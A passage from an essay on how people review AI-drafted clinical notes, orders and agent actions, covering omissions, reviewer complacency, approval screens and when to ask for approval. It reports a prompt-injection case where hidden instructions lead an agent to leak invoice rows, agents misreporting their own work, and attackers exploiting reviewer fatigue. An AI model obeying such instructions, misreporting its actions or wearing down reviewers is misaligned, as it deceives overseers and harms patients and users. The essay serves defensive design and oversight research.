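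Reviewers cannot detect some omissions by reading a single note. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* reports on a study of AI-generated case summaries in which words such as "disabled" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in descriptions of men. The summaries were more likely to leave out similar needs in women or describe them in milder terms. A social worker who reads one mild summary of a woman's needs has no reason to object to it. To notice the difference, the social worker would have to compare it with the summary of a man with the same needs, who may be a colleague's client.

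### What clinicians change

Edits seem an obvious way to find out what reviewers catch, since each one leaves a trace. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the AI draft with the final version of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at Irvine. They divided the changes into 713 units, each of which could involve several kinds of content. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0 per cent of the units, symptoms in 30.3 per cent, medication in 27.3 per cent and diagnoses in 25.9 per cent. Changes of terminology or style were much rarer. In one example, the draft had a patient taking "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra twice a day, and the clinician changed the dose to 500 mg.

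Clinicians were mostly editing the content that leads to actions, which is encouraging. But the sample included only edited notes, so it can't show how many notes were left unchanged. Without the audio, the researchers also couldn't tell corrections from changes made for taste, or check whether the final version was right.

The interviews suggest that clinicians make many edits for reasons other than correcting errors. Of the 30 clinicians, 17 said they edited to keep the record accurate, 26 to make the note more professional or quicker to read, and 25 for billing, legal or evidential reasons. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as protection in case the patient turned out to have lupus. That edit may also make the note more accurate, but a count of edits would include it even if the draft had no errors.

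Several clinicians added negative findings that the draft had left out, such as symptoms the patient had denied when asked. So doctors do catch omissions, at least where their training taught them to expect a particular line. A doctor who always asks about chest pain will look for the answer in the note. But the note has no expected place for the husband's remark about her breathing, so it looks complete without it.

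### Time to correct

O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in a simulation took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft, or an hour and a half for twenty visits. In the UCLA trial, doctors using Nabla spent an average of 3 minutes 49 seconds on the whole note. The settings differ, and the UCLA average presumably includes notes that no scribe drafted, but the comparison suggests that doctors in ordinary practice check less thoroughly than clinicians in a simulation.

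The evidence on patient messages is similar. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds a message in a New York University study, which reviewing and editing the drafts might offset. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and finds that in real-world pilots, clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts and measured time savings were inconsistent.

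Correcting a bad draft can take longer than writing a new one. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. In one, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea, and the AI suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. Comparing the draft with her message would not have revealed anything false. He had to think through the case from the beginning, which is the work the draft was supposed to save.

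Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the Dartmouth team, says that a physician who has to change 75 per cent of a drafted message may spend longer editing it than writing one from scratch. He guesses that the share needs to fall below 30 per cent before the benefit is substantial. Both figures are estimates, and the team has not yet measured how long doctors spend editing. If he is roughly right, doctors should discard poor drafts, but at the end of a long day they may be tempted to send one that is merely tolerable.

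Parker argues that social workers should keep the time these tools save so they can use it for checking. If managers add cases instead, staff lose that time, and the fourth premise fails however conscientious they are.

### Why better software may not help much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. A related problem, automation complacency, is that people watch a machine less closely as it proves more reliable. Biro and colleagues suggest that this happened in their simulation. Most of the drafts were fine, and Medical Economics quotes the researchers as saying that this "may have resulted in vigilance decrement".

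They didn't test this explanation, which would have meant giving some physicians more faulty drafts than others. Tiredness or a habit of seeing only what fits the answer already on the screen could also have produced the result. But the explanation is plausible, because a doctor who has checked thirty good notes in a row has learned to expect no errors and will probably read the thirty-first faster. Approval fatigue is a separate problem, since it comes from the number of requests and can set in even when many of them are bad.

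Complacency among reviewers could cancel out the benefits of better software. In an invented example, a clinic's AI scribe makes an error in 10 per cent of notes, and the doctors catch 70 per cent of the errors. Of 1,000 notes, 100 have an error and the doctors miss 30. The clinic then buys a scribe that makes errors in only 5 per cent of notes, but the doctors check less carefully and catch only 40 per cent. Now 50 notes have an error and the doctors again miss 30, so 3 per cent of all notes have an uncaught error with either scribe.

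The doctors found an error in about one note in 14 with the old scribe, and they find an error in one note in 50 with the new one. They would naturally conclude that the new scribe is more than three times as good, although the patients are no safer.

The catch rates are made up, and the real decline could be smaller. With errors in 5 per cent of notes, any catch rate above 40 per cent leaves patients better off than before. Even at exactly 40 per cent, the doctors save some effort. But it would be a mistake to assume that the new scribe has halved the errors in signed notes, and to cut review time as a result. The clinic can't check this assumption from its doctors' corrections, because they don't include the errors the doctors missed.

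### Links, recaps and planted errors

Abridge's links from the note to the transcript help with errors that are present in the text. If the doctor clicks on "sleep apnoea" and finds only the husband's remark, he can see that nobody made the diagnosis. But when the note omits something, he has no sentence to click on. The software could shade the parts of the transcript that the note doesn't use, but most of a conversation should stay out of the note, so he would have to look through a lot of irrelevant talk, such as remarks about parking. The simulation also gives some reason for caution, since those physicians could see the patient's message without clicking.

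Reviewing a draft immediately addresses the problem of fading memory. O'Kane and colleagues report that scribes produced a first draft of a 15-minute visit in about a minute, so a doctor could read it before the patient leaves. Some of the Irvine clinicians also summarise the plan aloud, problem by problem, at the end of the visit. This may make the draft more accurate too, because clinicians noticed that a draft could keep an earlier version of the patient's story unless someone restated the later one.

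A recap such as "No thyroid test, because your other clinic has just done one" gives the software a clear final decision and lets the patient object if it's wrong. The recap takes time while the next patient waits. Guo and colleagues also warn that doctors who tailor their speech to the software may slip into jargon and confuse the patient. Still, a plain-language recap looks like the best of these remedies for plans that someone raised and then dropped, because it removes the ambiguity before the software writes anything.

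A clinic could estimate what share of errors its reviewers miss by planting known mistakes in drafts, checking whether the doctor corrects them, and restoring the right text before each note takes effect. If it plants 100 errors and doctors catch 40, the true catch rate is probably between about 30 and 50 per cent. That is precise enough to distinguish the two scribes in the invented example. The tests might also keep doctors alert by making errors less rare.

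If the step that restores the correct text fails even once, a planted error could reach a patient, and the clinic will have deliberately put a false allergy in someone's record. A clinic could avoid this risk by starting with practice notes, although doctors who know it's a test may read more carefully than usual. If they still miss half the errors, the clinic has little reason to expect better in routine work. The practice set needs omissions as well as wrong doses, or it will test only the easier part of reviewing.

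### An AI second reader

A second AI model could read the transcript and the draft, and warn the doctor about problems before he signs. Fox and colleagues tested how well such models detect omissions. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. In 298 pairs the flawed version lacked a fact, and in the other 202 it had an added or altered one. A model that detects the error should give the flawed version the lower score. Guessing would do this half the time, a result of 0.5.

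Eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The task is harder in a clinic, where there is no intact version to compare with. When the models judged single notes, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect ones. Neither rewording the instruction nor taking a vote among several answers fixed this.

Fox and colleagues suspect that "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check, so they had the model list the facts that the transcript establishes, then look for each one in the note. A version that does this in separate steps flagged 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7 per cent of the good ones. A version that does it all in one request flagged 36.9 per cent, with false alarms on 6.2 per cent. Both tend to miss the omission if the fact is absent from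 its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes and 180 of them have an omission, the share that the UC Davis doctors reported. The one-request version would correctly flag about 66 of the 180, miss 114, and wrongly flag 51 other notes. The version with separate steps would correctly flag about 44, miss 136, and wrongly flag 22. These figures are only illustrative, because Fox and colleagues found that the thresholds they set on their test notes didn't carry over to notes from real products.

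A doctor may also read a note less carefully if the second reader has raised no warning. Suppose he catches 40 per cent of omissions when working alone, but only 20 per cent in notes without a warning. If he acts on every correct flag from the version with separate steps, the two together catch 24.6 per cent plus 20 per cent of the remaining 75.4 per cent. That makes 39.7 per cent, which is no better than the doctor alone. With the one-request version the total would be about 50 per cent, so the tool could still be worthwhile, but its warnings should name the missing fact, and a note without warnings shouldn't carry a green tick.

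If the doctor himself had to tick off each fact on the list, he would soon be ticking without reading. The lists that Fox and colleagues used averaged about 25 to 33 core facts per consultation, depending on the set, which for twenty patients is at least 500 ticks a day.

### When the audio is gone

All these checks depend on what the clinic has kept. O'Kane and colleagues note that products differ in how long they retain audio and transcripts, and that automatic deletion is preferred where appropriate. Deletion makes sense because a recording contains everything the patient said, including things she would never want in her record, and a vendor can't leak or train on audio it no longer has.

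A transcript is a poor substitute for the audio when the speech recognition software makes a mistake. O'Kane and colleagues describe a test on narrated orthodontic records in which one system transcribed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day as a minimum of ten minutes. Speech recognition also often garbles or drops short answers such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can be the only evidence of whether a patient said yes or no. If the vendor has deleted the audio, an AI second reader will find that the note matches the incorrect transcript, and only someone who was in the room can recognize the error.

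Whether the audio is deleted before or after the doctor signs therefore matters more than how many days it is kept. If a product deletes the audio as soon as the draft is ready, the doctor can't listen to it while reviewing. Keeping it for 30 days after the visit is long enough for most doctors, but not for the slowest signers in the dictation study. It would be safer to start the retention period when the doctor signs, with an upper limit so that a recording isn't kept for years because a draft was forgotten. If the doctor signs after that limit, the note should state that the recording had already been deleted.

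The patient may also want to check the note. If she reads it online a week later and finds a diagnosis of sleep apnoea that nobody gave her, the recording would quickly prove the error. Without it, she has only her memory to set against a signed medical record. Other patients would prefer the clinic to delete the recording the same evening, so the clinic could let each patient decide whether to have it kept when asking for her consent.

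## Approving an action drawn from a conversation

The draft note of the blood-pressure visit may include the line "Considered repeating thyroid test." The line is true, so the doctor can honestly sign the note. But if the software has also prepared a laboratory order for the test, the order is wrong, because he decided against the test a moment later. He can check the note by comparing it with what people said, but before approving the order he has to judge whether the test should now be done.

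### From mentioning to instructing

Much of what a doctor says about drugs and tests never becomes an instruction. People may mention a drug or test for any reason, consider it by raising it as an option, or decide that it will happen. They give an instruction when they tell someone to use the drug or do the test, with enough detail to do so.

| | Words in the visit | What belongs in the note | What belongs among the draft orders |
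|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | "Your other clinic checked your thyroid last month." | The earlier result | Nothing |
| Considering | "We could check it again. No, there's no point." | The idea, and why he dropped it | Nothing |
| Decision | "You should see the sleep clinic." | The plan to refer her | A referral that still lacks a clinic and a list of attachments |
| Instruction | "I'm sending your pharmacy a prescription for amlodipine, 10 mg, one a day." | The new dose | A prescription for him to check |

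Grammar is a poor guide to whether a doctor's statement is an order. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who puts a patient on Lasix, a drug for fluid retention, and wants a blood-sugar test in about a month. He then says "let's continue with omeprazole, 20 milligrams a day". The Lasix and the blood test are orders, but the omeprazole is not, because the patient already has a prescription and the doctor did not renew it. A note that lists omeprazole at 20 mg would be correct, but a new order for it could leave the patient with a second supply.

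Vendors differ in how they describe what their software looks for. In June, Abridge (2025) announced a pilot that brought up "medications mentioned during patient encounters" in the record system. A later update, Abridge's *Product Pulse*, describes software that picks up "spoken intent". These are marketing phrases and may not reflect how the product behaves. A hospital can check by acting out a visit in which the doctor names several drugs but prescribes only one. If any of the other drugs appear among the drafts, the software is picking up mentions, not just intent to prescribe.

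### How the software drafts an order

Suki (2025), a vendor of AI scribes, describes its own process in four steps. The software recognises an order in the conversation and extracts the details. It then fills in a structured form with the dosing instructions, quantity, refills, frequency and duration. It adds the codes needed for billing and documentation, and then "stages" the order, placing it in the record system to wait for the clinician. By this account, the clinician sees a prescription twice, first to accept, edit or reject it in Suki and then to sign it in the record system.

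The pharmacy can't fill a prescription for "amlodipine, ten". Hospitals keep a catalogue of the items their staff can order, and preference lists of the versions that a clinic or doctor usually chooses. Abridge matches its drafts to both. Matching keeps the software from ordering items that don't exist, but it can still pick the wrong one from several with similar names, and the wrong order looks as valid as the right one. If the preference list has amlodipine as "5 mg tablets, one a day" and the software picks that entry, the patient stays on her old dose.

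Software can also supply details that nobody said. According to HIT Consultant, Oracle's product infers the likely dosage, frequency and pharmacy from earlier orders, the patient's history and the doctor's favourites. This probably works well for a patient on a steady dose, but past orders are least useful when the doctor has just changed something. This patient's earlier orders are all for 5 mg, so if the microphone missed the new dose, the software would fill in 5 mg and undo the doctor's decision.

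Microsoft's products leave more of this work to the doctor. Microsoft's guide to Dragon Copilot describes how spoken instructions become free-text descriptions under an Orders tab, separate from the note. A dot appears on the tab when there is something to review. Microsoft's *Manage orders in DAX Copilot for Epic* adds that a hospital must do extra configuration before orders can go directly into its record system. A free-text description can't link to the wrong catalogue entry, but the doctor has to find the right one.

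### How accurate the drafts are

The best public test of order drafting is MEDIQA-OE 2025, a contest in which six teams extracted orders from doctor-patient conversations. The organisers, a team at Microsoft, had medically trained annotators make the answer key by reading simulated consultations and listing each order for a drug, laboratory test, scan or follow-up, as a doctor would enter it after the visit (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025, *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models*). The annotators' agreement score was 0.768, where 1 would be perfect, so even trained readers sometimes differ over what a doctor has ordered.

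The final test had 100 consultations containing 255 orders. The table gives the highest score that any team reached on each measure.

| Measure | What it checks | Best score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Whether the software lists the same orders as the annotators, with none missing or extra | 81.8 |
| Type | Whether it files each one correctly as a drug, test, scan or follow-up | 81.5 |
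| Description | How many words of the order agree | 66.8 |
| Source | Whether it finds the lines of conversation the order came from | 63.0 |
| Reason | How many words of the medical reason agree | 41.3 |

If a system had proposed exactly 255 orders, a match score of 81.8 would mean that about 209 matched real orders, 46 real orders were missing, and 46 proposals matched no real order. Some of the missing orders may be hard to notice. Corbeil and colleagues found that models occasionally merged several laboratory tests into one order, because doctors tend to name them together.

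None of these scores measures the share of orders a doctor could safely sign. The organisers paired orders by shared words, so an order can match and still have the wrong dose. "Amlodipine 5 mg daily" shares three of its four words with "amlodipine 10 mg daily", so it would score 75 out of 100 for description. "Furosemide 40 mg daily" is the same drug and dose as "Lasix 40 milligrams a day", but shares only the number and would score about 22.

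A newer model doesn't always do better. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026) reran the test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and a prompt from the organisers, and got a match score of 70.1. The winning team had scored higher using the much older GPT-4 with very detailed instructions, so prompt wording probably explains some of the gap.

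The researchers, who work at Amazon, also made the transcripts more like everyday speech. The score fell to 54.0 when "metformin 500 mg" became "same as last time", and to 52.2 when "order a lipid panel" became "run some bloodwork". Sound-alike errors such as "livid" for "lipid" lowered the score less, to 67.4.

They then let the software ask the doctor questions before finishing the draft. One question raised the score to about 60 on both kinds of vague transcript, and up to five questions raised it to between 65 and 69. On the original transcripts, questions did not improve the score. These results are an upper limit, because another AI model played the doctor and had the correct list of orders, while real doctors may be busy or mistaken.

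Questions can also make the result worse, as about 9 per cent did in the same team's tests on notes and billing codes from real visits. Often the software asked about something already settled, got an answer that added nothing, and rewrote a correct draft anyway. If a doctor answers "no change", the order should stay exactly as it was.

When tasks come from a meeting, the hard part is often working out whose they are. Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OSynth* on 238 simulated meetings. A set of OpenAI models scored 48.5 per cent for assigning tasks to the right person when given only the audio, and 69.0 per cent when also given lists of names, voice samples, emails and slides from the same organisation. A set of Google models went from 6.9 to 63.0 per cent, but under stricter scoring, so the two sets can't be compared.

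In one example, the software first assigned a task to "Bevan" and then, with its own notes from earlier meetings, to "Devin", neither of whom existed. It identified the right person, Devon Ashby, only with the full set of documents and voice samples. Porada and colleagues, who work at the meeting-assistant company Otter.ai, do not claim that the figures apply to real recordings. The voice samples also again raise the question of whether people at a meeting have agreed to let software recognise them by voice.

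At the furniture company, a wrong name could mean that nobody gets the second quote. The colleague who promised to get it sees no task on his list and may assume that someone else has it, while the colleague who receives the task may delete it as a mistake. The assistant could avoid this by asking each person to accept a task before listing it as theirs, which would also catch tasks that nobody agreed to do.

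### What the doctor needs to see

With drafts of this quality, the doctor needs enough on the screen to find a mistake without searching the record. The software should show him exactly what his click will do, including the drug, strength, instructions and quantity, and whether it also stops the old prescription. It should also name the recipient, because a correct prescription sent to the wrong pharmacy still means an extra trip for the patient, and a letter sent to the wrong clinic discloses her medical history to strangers.

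The doctor also needs to see the words that the order is based on, with the speaker and the time. The quotation should include the last thing anyone said on the subject. "We could check it again" seems to support a thyroid test until the doctor reads the reply, "No, there's no point." He should also be able to play the recording, since the best system in the contest scored only 63.0 for finding the right lines.

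The approval screen should mark anything uncertain, especially details that nobody said in the conversation, and show where those details came from. It should also tell the approver whether the action can be undone, and until when. For example, a clinician can cancel a blood test until someone draws the blood, but can't recall a message that the patient has read.

Here is a poor screen for the amlodipine order:

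> **Medication order ready**
>
> Amlodipine, as discussed with patient.
>
> [Approve] [Remind me later]

"As discussed" would fit the old dose as well as the new one. The doctor can't see where the order is going and has no way to refuse it. A good screen for the same order might look like this:

| Label | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Order | Amlodipine 10 mg tablets. Take one a day. 28 tablets, no refills. |
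| Also changes | Stops the current prescription for 5 mg tablets. |
| Goes to | Hill Street Pharmacy, as soon as you sign. |
| Based on | You, at 10:14: "Let's go up from 5 to 10." [Play recording] |
| Nobody said | Quantity (from your usual orders). Pharmacy (from her record). |
| Still open | What she should do with the 5 mg tablets she has at home. |
| To undo | Cancel here until the pharmacy dispenses it. After that, phone them. |
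| Buttons | [Sign] [Edit] [Reject] |

The "Still open" line is there because the patient could otherwise take a 5 mg and a 10 mg tablet together. The order itself is correct, so a doctor who checked only the order would not think of this risk.

The screen has about ninety words, which take over twenty seconds to read at four words a second. Nabla saved roughly that much time on an average note in the UCLA trial. A doctor with three orders per visit would spend more than a minute reading them. Putting whatever differs from the patient's last prescription at the top would let the doctor start with the lines most likely to matter.

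### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Even a complete description of an action may not reveal a problem that began several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". While doing this, the agent reads a document that contains hidden instructions, and it copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user allows that kind of email to that recipient, and the file name looks harmless, but sending the file would give the auditor the full invoice rows, which the user had ruled out.

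Suppose the patient agrees that the sleep clinic may have her breathing history but nothing about her past depression. The software reads her whole record, writes a background summary and attaches it to the referral. The doctor sees a request to send "referral and background.pdf" to the right clinic. He is allowed to read her record, write a summary and send a referral, so no single step looks wrong. To respect her wishes, he would have to know what went into the attachment.

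Hossain and colleagues propose describing the consequence of the whole chain of steps. Their screen quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action, and connects it to the earlier steps in one statement, with links to the evidence. For the referral, the statement might read, "The attachment draws on her mental-health notes. You are about to send it to the sleep clinic." A separate monitor supplies the facts by recording what the agent does, and it never uses the agent's own description of its work.

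To be cautious, the monitor treats every new file as containing everything the agent read to make it. It would link the background summary to the mental-health notes even if the software had copied nothing from them, and the doctor would have to open the summary to check. If the monitor lacks the records to judge an action, it reports the result as unknown instead of safe.

To test the screen, the researchers asked 80 volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

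| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the original restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

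Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts, and the benefit of organising them is less certain. After adjustment, the new screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. This is discouraging because readers most need help with these cases.

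The volunteers were unpaid recruits from social media who knew nothing about the organisations whose files they were protecting. Half the requests they saw were unsafe. A doctor might see one unsafe request in a thousand, and may have stopped reading the consequence line by the time it appears.

The monitor did better when it could block actions itself. In a separate test, it caught 107 of 120 violations and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless actions. With blocking switched on, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104. But when part of the record of the agent's steps was missing, the share of multi-step violations the monitor caught fell from 86.2 to 63.8 per cent. A clinic whose scribe, record system and referral service come from three companies may well have gaps in that record.

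### When the agent describes its own work

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that a person's approval means little unless the person "can independently see into the loop". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person who approves an agent's action usually relies on the agent's own account of it.
2. Agents sometimes give misleading accounts. They may conceal a failure, or offer reasoning that did not drive what they did.
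3. The person can't detect a misleading account by reading it more carefully.
4. So the approval is no protection against the errors that the account hides.

The second premise rests on other researchers' studies, and it doesn't require an agent to intend to deceive. An assistant could write "Referral sent with relevant records" after the sending failed, or after it attached twenty years of medical history. The doctor would need a receipt from the clinic to discover the failure, or a list of the attached files to discover the extra records.

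Such approvals still have some value. The doctor knows that he chose 10 mg, so if the agent reports an order for 5 mg, he can object without seeing anything else. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw only a short description still refused 45 per cent of the unsafe requests, compared with about 8 per cent of the harmless ones. The approval fails when the agent's account is wrong in a way that fits what the doctor already believes.

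Full independence is also impossible. The quotation on the good screen comes from the scribe's transcript, so it would repeat any mishearing. The doctor needs at least one source that the agent did not write, such as the audio, the current prescription in the record, or the order exactly as the pharmacy will receive it. The screen should therefore show the order as the record system holds it, not the language model's paraphrase.

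Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if a company counts quick approvals as success and trains its agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed requests that people approve without thinking. They do not claim to have observed this. A vendor could reduce the risk by training on whether orders turned out to be correct, though that takes longer to find out than whether a doctor approved them.

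### Should signing the note release the orders?

If the doctor has read the note and its plan is right, approving each order separately can seem like bureaucracy. A single signature for the note and its orders would save clicks. It would also prevent cases where he signs the note but overlooks the dot on the Orders tab, and the patient waits for a referral that nobody has sent. Mitchell and colleagues offer some support for combining the decisions, recommending that people review a complete unit of work together because related actions are easier to judge side by side.

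The note doesn't contain the orders. The plan may read "increase amlodipine to 10 mg, refer to sleep clinic", which is correct and complete as a note but doesn't include the pharmacy, quantity or attachments. If signing the note also released the orders, the doctor would be approving details he never saw. His signature could also release a thyroid test merely because the note correctly lists one as considered.

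Correcting the note can also leave the order wrong. Suppose both list a dose of 5 mg, and the doctor corrects the note to 10 mg. Unless the software also updates the order, it will still go out at 5 mg when he signs. If the software does update the order, the doctor needs to see it again before it goes out.

Timing is also a problem. Doctors in the dictation study often took about a day or longer to sign a note. If the signature also released the prescription, many patients would wait until the next day for their tablets. Doctors would respond by signing notes sooner, with the patient still in the room, and would have less time to check them.

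So signing the note should not release the orders. But the note and the orders can share a screen, with each order shown in full beside the matching line of the plan. The doctor could then accept several orders with one click, provided he can see each of them and remove any he doesn't want. If he changes a dose in the note, the software should flag the matching order and hold it until he has looked at it. If he signs the note while an order is still waiting, a reminder that names the order ("Sleep clinic referral not sent") would alert him to an order left in a forgotten tab without sending it for him.

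## Deciding which actions must wait for a person

The good approval screen for a single prescription takes over twenty seconds to read. A doctor should probably spend that time on a change of dose, but not on a reminder to himself to look up the sleep clinic's address. If he has to approve both, he may have less patience left for the prescription. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which actions must wait for his approval.

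### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Software designers faced this choice long before language models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz described LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people turn emails into calendar entries. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something, then did nothing, asked them, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. It had learned to make these estimates from about 1,000 sample messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

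LookOut chose actions by their expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. The values in this table are invented and use Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1.

| | She wants an appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut opens the calendar | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| LookOut asks | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If the probability that the user wants an appointment is q, opening the calendar is worth q + 0.2(1 − q), asking is worth 0.8, and doing nothing is worth 0.4q + (1 − q). With these values, LookOut should do nothing when q is below one third, ask when q is between one third and three quarters, and open the calendar when q is above three quarters. Users could also set the two thresholds themselves.

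The thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so LookOut should then require a higher probability that the person wants the window before opening it. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999) applies similar reasoning to the timing of messages, weighing the disruption of interrupting a person against the harm of delaying the message.

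LookOut was an easy case because the user still had to save the appointment, so a wrong guess only irritated her for a moment. She also only had to say what she wanted, which she knew. A doctor who has to approve a referral letter may approve it without noticing an error. A rule for approvals therefore has to allow for the reviewer's mistakes as well as the software's.

### When a request is worth its cost

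Suppose the software has prepared an action and could carry it out by itself. Whether it should ask first depends on six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The chance that the action is wrong |
| L | The loss if a wrong action takes effect |
| d | The chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action |
| c | The cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and any delay |
| f | The chance that the reviewer refuses a right action |
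| B | The value of a right action |

If the software doesn't ask, the expected loss from errors is p·L. If it does, a wrong action gets through only when the reviewer misses it, so that loss falls to p·(1 − d)·L. But the request itself costs c, and the reviewer will sometimes refuse an action that was right, at an expected cost of (1 − p)·f·B. Asking is therefore better when

p·L > p·(1 − d)·L + c + (1 − p)·f·B

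Subtracting p·(1 − d)·L from both sides leaves

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents, and the right side is what the review costs.

Suppose that 2 per cent of a clinic's prepared orders are wrong and each wrong order does $500 of harm. Asking a doctor to approve an order costs $2, and the doctor refuses 1 per cent of the right orders, each worth $20. If the doctor catches 60 per cent of the wrong orders, asking prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × 500 = $6 of harm per order. It costs 2 + 0.98 × 0.01 × 20, or about $2.20, so the software should ask. If the doctor catches only 10 per cent, asking prevents just $1 of harm per order and costs more than it saves.

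Over 1,000 orders, the careful doctor stops 12 of the 20 wrong ones and saves $6,000, at a cost of about $2,200. The careless doctor stops 2 and saves $1,000 at the same cost. A doctor must catch about 22 per cent of the wrong orders to break even. In the simulation with patient messages, physicians caught a third of the errors, which is above that rate but not by much.

Orders may be unsafe to send even when asking isn't worthwhile. With the careless doctor, wrong orders still cost an average of $10 per order if nobody reviews them. The inequality compares asking with letting the action proceed, and leaves out Horvitz's third option of doing nothing. If the loss were $5,000 instead of $500 and the doctor still caught 10 per cent of wrong orders, asking would be better than not asking, but the average order would do about $73 of net harm even after his review. The clinic should then have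 the doctor write such orders himself instead of having the software prepare them, unless it can find a way to help him catch more errors.

A better screen can raise the catch rate, but it takes longer to read, and in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues it also led people to refuse more harmless requests. If the invented clinic had that experiment's figures for the short description and the screen organised around consequences, and the cost of asking were proportional to the time taken, the short description would be slightly better at a loss of $500. The fuller screen would be better above about $525, and far better at $5,000. The experiment was too unlike a clinic for $525 to be used as a threshold, but it does seem right that a clinic should reserve its most detailed screens for the actions that can do the most damage.

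### Is asking more often safer?

Asking a person to approve every action can make people less safe, because the share of errors the person catches changes with the number of requests they get. If that share stayed the same, extra requests would do no harm, since each would give the person another chance to catch an error.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who becomes less reliable after too many requests. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or installing software, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. A guard program scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests. After that, the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20 per cent.

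| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard asks about all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Under the safest policy, the guard sends well over half the actions to a reviewer, but not all of them. Sending too few lets dangerous actions through without review, and sending every action wears the reviewer out on harmless ones.

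Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumed fatigue, and no people took part. Real reviewers take breaks, which the simulated one doesn't, and they make mistakes even when fresh. The model shows that asking for approval more often can be less safe, but a clinic would have to measure its own doctors' catch rates on quiet and busy days to learn whether it is asking too often.

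The expected-cost rule can account for fatigue if c includes the attention that one request takes from the others. Suppose a doctor answers 40 requests a day, each with an expected loss of $10, and adding one more request a day lowers his catch rate on all 40 by half a percentage point. The extra harm is 40 × 0.005 × 10 = $2 a day, which raises the cost of the new request from $2 to $4. A designer who considers each kind of action separately will miss this cost and add too many requests.

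An attacker can also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, the reviewer tired after 25 requests. When the guard sent 88 per cent of routine actions to the reviewer, adding 50 harmless actions was enough for the attack to succeed 40 per cent of the time. When the guard sent 26 per cent, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

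Companies that sell agents now warn that frequent approval requests make people less careful. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, lists sending every action to a person as a mistake because it produces "rubber-stamp approvals". Anthropic and Perplexity both told the American standards agency NIST that people who get used to confirmation prompts begin to approve them without scrutiny. These companies have a commercial interest in agents that interrupt less, but admitting that their own safeguard becomes less effective with use doesn't help them sell agents.

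Users' acceptance rate is very weak evidence of how carefully they review, though a vendor might offer it as such. In the invented clinic, the doctor who catches 60 per cent of wrong orders accepts 97.8 per cent of all the orders he sees, and the one who catches 10 per cent accepts 98.8 per cent. The rates are close because nearly all the orders are right. To tell the two doctors apart, the clinic would have to plant errors or have someone else recheck a sample.

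### What happens when people stop looking

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing access to people's files. ("YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent act without asking.) Of these reports, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm.

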